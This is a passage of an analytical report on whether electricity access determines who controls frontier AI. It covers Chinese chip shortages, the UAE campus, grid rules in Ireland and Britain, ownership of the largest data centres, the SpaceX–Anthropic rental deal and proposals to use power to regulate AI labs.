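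Huawei doesn't have enough chips to use that much power. By Cottier and Bye's count, it had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Even if a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, all these chips together would equal about 920,000 H100s, which is less than Colossus 2 alone.

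Horinger isn't growing very fast either. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start this month and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. It expects Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1,824,000 H100s a year earlier.

### Why China is short of chips

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory to supply its processor with data quickly enough to avoid idle time. American export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips, to this memory and to the equipment for making both. For its AI chips, Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory makers that are still increasing production, and on factories that can't make the smallest, most energy-efficient transistors.

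Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei plans to improve its chips mainly by stacking circuits vertically, and the first Ascend chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

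The software tools for Chinese chips are also a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes them as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

Huawei has shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). This also suggests that Chinese companies don't have more chips than they can power, since Huawei would otherwise have plenty to export.

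Bigger Chinese sites are coming. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so a cluster of 160,000 would match about 78,000 H100s, roughly the size of Horinger today.

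### The UAE campus

The UAE has a small power system but has access to American chips. In May 2025, the UAE and US presidents unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1 GW first phase, under an agreement between their governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners.

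At full size the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE's only nuclear plant produces about that much. The plan is to power the campus with nuclear, solar and gas. Abu Dhabi is also building 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries, meant to deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027. The design resembles the solar and battery network described earlier for a gigawatt site, but long cloudy spells are much less of a problem in Abu Dhabi.

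Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW are finished and moving into testing. If they were filled with Nvidia chips and did as much computing per watt as Colossus 2, they would do nearly three times as much computing as Horinger.

G42 and its partners need American export licences to fill their campus in the UAE with chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The American government wants to keep the chips from reaching China and to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. At about 2.1 kW per chip, 35,000 chips would use only about 75 MW, so G42 and its partners will need more licences as the campus grows. An American government unhappy with the UAE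 could slow the project by withholding them, even if the campus had enough power.

War is the other big risk. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, its armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. The UAE is now replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some of which would be underground or ringed with air defences, according to a Reuters report described in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether the government had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. The consortium is meanwhile preparing the next phase at the original site.

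Spreading data centres across more sites would lose some of the UAE's speed advantage, because each site needs its own substation and spare equipment. Carnegie modelled a long war that delays projects by a year, raises construction costs by 20 per cent and adds 1 per cent of capital cost a year in insurance. In that case, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries, and a typical site there is worth about 8 per cent less than an American one.

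### Ireland and Britain

Ireland has restricted grid connections for data centres for longer than almost any other country. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to assess data centre applications by the site's location and whether it could generate its own power or reduce its demand. EirGrid then largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, because sites with earlier contracts used more of the capacity they had already contracted.

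In December 2025 Ireland's regulator began allowing new large data centres to connect to the grid again, on strict terms. Each must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its full demand and is available to the grid. Within six years, it must also get 80 per cent of its annual energy from new renewable sources in Ireland. A gigawatt site using 6.57 TWh a year would need about 5.3 TWh from those sources, the output of roughly 2 GW of wind turbines. Ireland has built only about 5 GW of wind in over thirty years. The site would also raise the country's 6 GW peak demand by a sixth. The terms may work well for sites of 50 or 100 MW, but developers would probably build a frontier-scale campus elsewhere.

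To get more data centres built, Britain has created AI Growth Zones, which offer faster planning approval, cheaper electricity and priority for grid connections. The government had named five by early 2026. Carnegie reports a target of bringing connections forward by up to five years, which has yet to be met. Connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere, so this would be a large improvement.

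The electricity discount matters much less than avoiding delay. In Scotland it is worth up to about £24 per MWh, or around $200 million a year for a gigawatt site, while a year's delay with idle servers costs $4 billion. These figures support Carnegie's view that governments waste money when they subsidise power for data centres.

Britain's reform of its grid connection queue has had mixed results. The queue of power plants and storage projects had passed 700 GW, and in December 2025 the system operator gave priority to 283 GW that were ready to build and fitted the national energy plan. But it didn't require customers seeking power to fit the plan, and their queue was growing even faster, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW, so many of those requests must be speculative, as in Texas, and the genuine ones are stuck behind them.

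The European Union is further behind. Its Gigafactories programme would support up to five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene was already running that many, and the European Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals.

### Would an American power shortage hand AI to China or the Gulf?

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the tightest limit on American computing, and therefore on American leadership in AI. In 2024, IFP expected that AI data centres worldwide would need over 130 GW more power by 2030 while American generation would grow by only 30 GW, so most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad.

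IFP's supply forecast already looks too low. If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output, wind turbines 40 per cent and gas plants 60 per cent, the plants planned for 2026 alone would produce about 19 GW on average. This is nearly two-thirds of the growth IFP expected by 2030, though some plants will be delayed and old ones will close. Carnegie estimates that the United States still had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025.

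Carnegie says China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. A worse power shortage in the United States would not give China more chips. Power could decide the AI contest between the two countries only if China first made or imported far more chips.

Looser export rules could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would have nearly three times the August computing capacity of Colossus 2. They would need perhaps 5.5 GW including cooling, less than 4 per cent of the dependable capacity China added in 2025. An American company might wait years for that much power, so exports on that scale would make China's power supply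 a real advantage.

Cheap electricity can't make up for inefficient chips. Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger, in China, and $32,000 at Colossus 2. The Horinger figure is uncertain because both sites work out at nearly $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI applied the same cost per megawatt to both. But even if Horinger cost half as much, its computing would still cost about $7,000 more per H100-equivalent. Free electricity wouldn't close that gap, because the power to run one H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 for five years costs only about $2,400 at $60 per MWh.

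The argument is stronger for the 2030s. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and American power shortages get worse at the same time. Huawei's roadmap suggests that China is unlikely to master these machines before 2030. But power plants and transmission lines take so long to build that America's supply in the early 2030s depends partly on decisions it makes now.

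The Gulf states can get the chips if the US government permits it, but they generate too little electricity to replace the United States as the main host of AI data centres. Together they generated about 800 TWh in 2023. Berkeley forecasts that American data centres' annual electricity use will grow by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, more than half that amount. If American companies own the chips in Abu Dhabi, a move there changes where the models run more than who controls them. The UAE would still gain some leverage, since a host government can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its power.

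If American projects slow down, the work will probably spread among several countries. In Carnegie's model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Chips that American sites can't power would go wherever export rules allow, and those rules are much looser for Finland and Canada than for China.

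## Does access to power decide who controls frontier AI?

A company that gets a gigawatt years before its rivals clearly has an advantage. Some people go further and argue that access to power will decide who controls frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developing frontier models takes gigawatts of power in a few places.
2. Power is harder to get than chips, money or anything else the work requires.
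3. Companies that secure power can therefore shut out those that don't.
4. Control of frontier AI then passes to whoever supplies the power, whether cloud companies, utilities or governments.

### What "control" can mean

Amazon owns the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the right to use the chips. The local utility, a regulator or a court could delay or cut the site's power, and Amazon could in principle withdraw the chips. Anthropic decides which models to train there, how to test them and who may use them.

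Only that last power is direct control of frontier AI. Owning a site, having the right to use it, and being able to cut it off matter to the extent that they give influence over the models. A landlord could demand a say in how an AI company trains its models and threaten to evict the company if it refuses, but that is much harder than collecting rent.

Anthropic has tried to keep its suppliers out of such decisions. Under the share structure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the founders' company gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. One class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", has no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing (Forlini, *Anthropic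 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). If they hold mostly non-voting shares, as seems likely, any influence they have over Claude would have to come from their supply contracts.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI both own large data centres and build models in them, so for these companies the distinction matters less.

### How much power has to be in one place

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even the largest training runs that year, at 100 to 150 MW, would have used less than a tenth of that capacity. AI companies use the rest of their capacity for experiments, smaller runs and answering users. A model can answer users from any site with enough chips to hold a copy of it.

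Google is the best evidence that a company can do without a giant site. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, more than any other company, yet none of its sites is among the five largest by IT power. Anthropic is also spreading its computing across several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), developers are building five data centres for its use, with 1.43 GW of IT power in total and 430 MW at the largest.

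The largest training runs are growing, though, and if they reach the projected 1 to 2 GW by 2028, few sites will be able to host one. Developers would then have to split runs between sites. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns SpaceXAI, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to two other campuses more than ten miles away, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Signals between the sites took too long, the network equipment was ageing, and Colossus 1 contained several generations of chips.

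Distance alone probably wasn't the problem. Light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and other developers have synchronised training over longer distances. Old network equipment can add much longer delays, and the slowest chips hold back the rest. A developer that plans several sites as one system can avoid both problems, but joining up sites built separately is harder.

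Better chips also reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing per megawatt at the record sites has therefore grown by about 40 per cent a year. So far companies have used this gain to do more computing rather than to save power. OpenAI, for example, tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025.

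Frontier AI therefore needs gigawatts in total, but most of that power can be used at sites far apart, which makes it harder for any one utility or county to delay a company's work. A company still has to keep finding new power, because revenue from users pays for the next model and a lab that couldn't serve them would soon struggle to afford its training runs. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, Forlini reports.

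### Power against chips and money

"Power is probably the forever bottleneck," says Jason Tofsky, who runs investment banking for digital infrastructure at Goldman Sachs. The bank expects data centres' power demand worldwide to grow by 170 per cent between 2025 and 2030, according to Mills. That is high compared with the IEA's forecast that their electricity use will rise by 96 per cent over the same period.

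Horton cites an April Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of American data centre campuses planned for 2026 was under construction. Few of the other campuses can have opened by the end of the year. But the figure doesn't show whether a lack of power held them up, because developers also put off construction when they have no tenant, loan or chips.

If power is the tightest limit, chips should pile up in warehouses, and if chips are, buildings with power should stand empty. In 2025 CSIS saw chips piling up at the biggest cloud companies. Later evidence points more towards a shortage of chips. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave presumably orders chips to fit the space it has, so this doesn't prove that power was plentiful, but lack of power didn't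 leave its chips idle for long. SpaceX has warned investors that it needs significantly more AI chips than it can get, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

Computer memory has become scarce too. The price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the blogger Alderson, who blames most data centre delays on shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers. The chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks chips and memory will be tighter limits than power by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, quotes him as saying that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". He expects the country to add 20 GW a year through gas plants, reactor restarts and grid upgrades. That forecast looks optimistic given the long waits for turbines and transformers.

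Money is a third candidate. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI traced how investors came to lend nearly all of that sum:

- Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A new company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt.
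- Separate companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build the five data centres. They lease them to Fluidstack, which rents them on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier labs in the near term. That seems right for a lab backed by Google and Broadcom. But Epoch AI also found that spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so the biggest builders increasingly depend on lenders as well.

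People in this debate tend to name the limit closest to their own business. Goldman earns fees by raising money for power plants and data centres, and it heads the list of banks selling Anthropic's shares. The Information called capital the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, all of which need a great deal of capital to buy the chips they rent out. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, made its name analysing chips. Epoch AI doesn't sell power plants or chips, but it does sell research and advice. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to evidence about idle chips and empty buildings than to general impressions.

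Money also solves a power shortage more easily than a chip shortage. A developer who can't wait for the grid can pay for on-site power, and if one of the roughly 3,000 utilities in the United States refuses, another may agree. Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, and a new factory takes more than a year or two to build, however much anyone spends. Power probably causes more of the delays at individual sites, but chip suppliers are in a much better position than power suppliers to decide which companies can grow.

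### Who owns and who uses the largest sites

The owners of the biggest sites mostly don't keep them for their own models. They would if companies with power could shut out those without it. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for IT power and its lists of owners and users.

| Site | IT power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
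| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Of the five owners, only Meta keeps its whole site for itself. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has agreed to merge with SpaceX, but Anthropic and OpenAI are independent customers, and each uses two of the five sites.

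The five sites together have 4.4 GW, or 28 per cent of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks. Each belongs to a different company, and the largest has only 8 per cent. Since Epoch AI's data covers less than half of the world's AI computing, the true shares are probably about half as large. No single owner has a large enough share to shut out a rival, though all five acting together could do a lot of damage.

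Owning a record-breaking site has also helped SpaceXAI less than one would expect if access to power decided who controls frontier AI. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI, which rented nearly all of its computing capacity, had about 1.7 million. Epoch AI regards OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders in language models, and both reached that position mainly by using chips owned by other companies.

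Former Bitcoin miners are the clearest case of companies that had early access to power but don't control AI. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 had large grid connections before most AI companies wanted them, and are now developing three of the five data centres for Anthropic. Those scarce connections helped them secure valuable leases, but they have no say over Claude.

### SpaceX's deal with Anthropic

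SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train its own model, Grok, but in May 2026 it rented the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Under the first terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's stock market filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at almost $45 billion.

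The deal soon grew. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
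| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic had agreed to pay a very high rent, $15 billion a year for data centre capacity that would cost about $13 billion to $18 billion to build at $30 billion per gigawatt. In June the deal covered about 325,000 chips, of which 220,000 were at Colossus 1 and used a little over 300 MW. If each of the other 105,000, at Colossus 2, uses one to two times as much power as a chip at Colossus 1, the total is about 450 to 600 MW. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

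SpaceX told investors it made the deal to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, while Bloomberg attributed the deal to the trouble SpaceX's own teams had using the site. Both can be true, since a site that is awkward for training Grok is likely to go unused. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to answer its subscribers' requests, which doesn't require a fast link to another campus.

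The 90-day notice period is the dangerous part for Anthropic. SpaceX could give notice in January and have the first group of chips back by early April and the second by the end of May. Anthropic couldn't build a replacement in that time. It has committed to buying a lot of other capacity, but according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of those commitments depend on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that spending is due by the end of September 2027. In the year to that date, Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion on firmer commitments and roughly $35 billion at SpaceX. Losing SpaceX would therefore remove about two-fifths of the computing it plans to buy that year.

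Elon Musk asked for this exit. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote in May. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended.

But SpaceX would lose a lot of money by using the exit. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX could probably find another tenant, but perhaps not at once or at the same price. The notice period also lets Anthropic leave if it finds something cheaper. SpaceX more than doubled Anthropic's supply between June and October and postponed its own right to take it back, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to cripple a rival.

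Google rents computing capacity from SpaceX too. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027. Google owns more AI computing capacity than anyone, so its need to rent suggests that even the best-supplied company is short. The deal also suggests that owners of spare capacity will sell it to almost anyone who can pay. Still, the arrangement gives SpaceX a strong bargaining position and a lot of its competitors' money, which it can spend on its own models.

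### Smaller developers and universities

Companies with less revenue than Anthropic can also rent computing capacity if investors will fund them. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month until 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. Reflection didn't have to find a site, negotiate with a utility or buy a turbine, but it did need investors willing to commit billions, including Nvidia, whose chips SpaceX uses.

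A small company that wants its own site faces steeper terms than a large one. Dominion's discount for excellent credit can reduce the collateral required for a gigawatt by $1.05 billion. A company that didn't qualify and borrowed that sum at 8.5 per cent would initially pay $89 million a year in interest. That is a modest handicap for a company that can raise $30 billion to build the site. Long contracts are a bigger obstacle. A utility that wants a promise of payments for 15 or 25 years will reasonably prefer Google to a company that might fail within five years.

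The difference in borrowing costs is larger. Investors in Anthropic's TPUs accepted 5.75 per cent on most of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed but wanted 8.5 per cent on the debt it didn't guarantee. On $30 billion, a difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $825 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

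Such guarantees can give a supplier control if payments stop. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centres for Anthropic, Google can take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom can take over the lease on the TPUs if Anthropic defaults. Google also received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer. A small lab that relies on a rival's credit to grow may therefore give that rival the right to take over its computers if it runs into financial trouble.

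The large labs' growth could shrink everyone else's share of AI computing. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their computing every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Other users would still have more computing than they do today, because the total would have grown so much, but they would fall far behind the frontier.

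Universities are mostly limited by the price of computing rather than by access to power. A research cluster of 1,000 chips needs only one or two megawatts, too little to count as a large load almost anywhere. At the rate Anthropic agreed to in June, renting those chips would cost about $46 million a year. Few universities would pay that much, and cheaper chips are available, but rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. After a rise of that size, a fixed grant buys 23 per cent less computing. Faster grid connections would help these universities only by slowly increasing the supply of computing for everyone.

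### How suppliers and governments have used their leverage

Cloud companies have the most direct leverage over the independent labs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. The cloud companies may also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. The warning is about what could happen, and companies selling shares have to disclose such risks. No big cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab to help its own models.

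Anthropic is still paying a lot to reduce the risk. It has built software that moves work between different companies' chips, and it plans to lease data centres more directly through its Anthropic Direct programme, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, so Anthropic will still depend on other companies, but that dependence will be spread across more of them.

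Utilities have used their leverage to get money, time and flexibility, including promises from xAI and OpenAI to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. Neither TVA nor Georgia Power is known to have asked for a say in how the chips would be used. They would have trouble doing so, because the terms on which they must serve customers concern electricity.

Governments have gone further. Texas held up requests for hundreds of gigawatts pending an audit, New York paused environmental permits, and the US government decides how many chips G42 can install in Abu Dhabi. If a court ordered SpaceXAI to shut down the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 2, Anthropic could lose computing capacity there even though it isn't a party to the case. Officials can use these powers to cause serious delays, but they have used them over concerns about power bills, pollution and national security, and have left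 the design of models to the companies.

### Using power to slow or supervise AI

Some people want governments to use this leverage to regulate AI itself. The most ambitious attempt is the national moratorium proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop data centre construction until Congress required government approval of AI products before release.

Power is an attractive tool for controlling frontier AI because a lab can't hide a gigawatt-scale site the way it can hide a training method. The substation, turbines and several hundred cooling units are too conspicuous. Epoch AI already tracks such sites from outside, and a government could do it more thoroughly. Large sites also need approvals from existing public bodies, whereas a new AI regulator might take years to set up.

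The newsletter debatearguments argues that a halt to construction would come too late, because existing data centres can already train even the largest models anyone seriously proposes. That is plausible for the next year or two, but a lasting halt would eventually limit training at a single site. Colossus 2 could hold some of the runs projected for 2028, but not the 4 GW runs projected for 2030.

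A halt would affect the labs' total computing sooner, but unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep growing by outbidding other users for existing chips. From a 15 to 20 per cent share, they could in theory expand five to seven times before running out of chips to take. Start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses would lose access first. Owners could also fit newer chips in the same buildings, though the Sanders bill's ban on upgrades might prevent this. A moratorium meant to restrain the leading labs could therefore increase their lead for several years.

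A government could instead allow construction on conditions, such as safety tests for models trained at the site. Federal land is an easy place to start because the government is the landlord and can write the conditions into the lease. Conditions are harder to apply elsewhere because permits and power contracts bind the owner or developer, who may not be the one training the model. Colossus 1 went from Grok to Claude with no change to the building, so a condition on its building permit could easily have named the wrong company.

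Putting the duty on whoever rents out the chips would make more sense. A cloud company knows who its large customers are and roughly how much computing each one uses, while a utility sees only the total number of megawatts. A law could require owners of large sites to report those customers to an AI regulator, and to stop serving any lab that failed the regulator's tests. Labs that own their sites would have to report on themselves, so the regulator would need inspectors. Power data would still help it check that nobody had failed to report a large data centre.

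A blunter option is to cut off electricity to a data centre running a dangerous model, much as Texas can disconnect large customers in a grid emergency. But a site with its own turbines would keep running, and so would copies of the model at other sites. Disconnection would also stop everything else running in the data centre, including services that hospitals or banks might rely on. If AI companies came to see utilities as regulators, they would have another reason to build private power plants.

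Horton describes another possibility, in which American AI grows more slowly because the country failed to build enough power supply, even though nobody chose to slow it. A shortage slows whichever companies have trouble getting a transformer or a county board's approval, however careful they are with their models, and it may encourage the others to hurry. People worried about AI might still welcome the extra time, but a deliberate slowdown could at least set the same rules for every lab.

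The public may have the most leverage. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a former congressman says that Americans may have to spend a trillion dollars or more on the grid and accept nuclear plants near their homes, for a technology that its own makers say will take their jobs. Voters who object to those terms can refuse the power lines even if they don't know how to regulate a model. In return for their consent, AI companies could offer outside testing or limits on what they release, as well as lower bills, but the agreements so far have been about electricity, water, noise and money.
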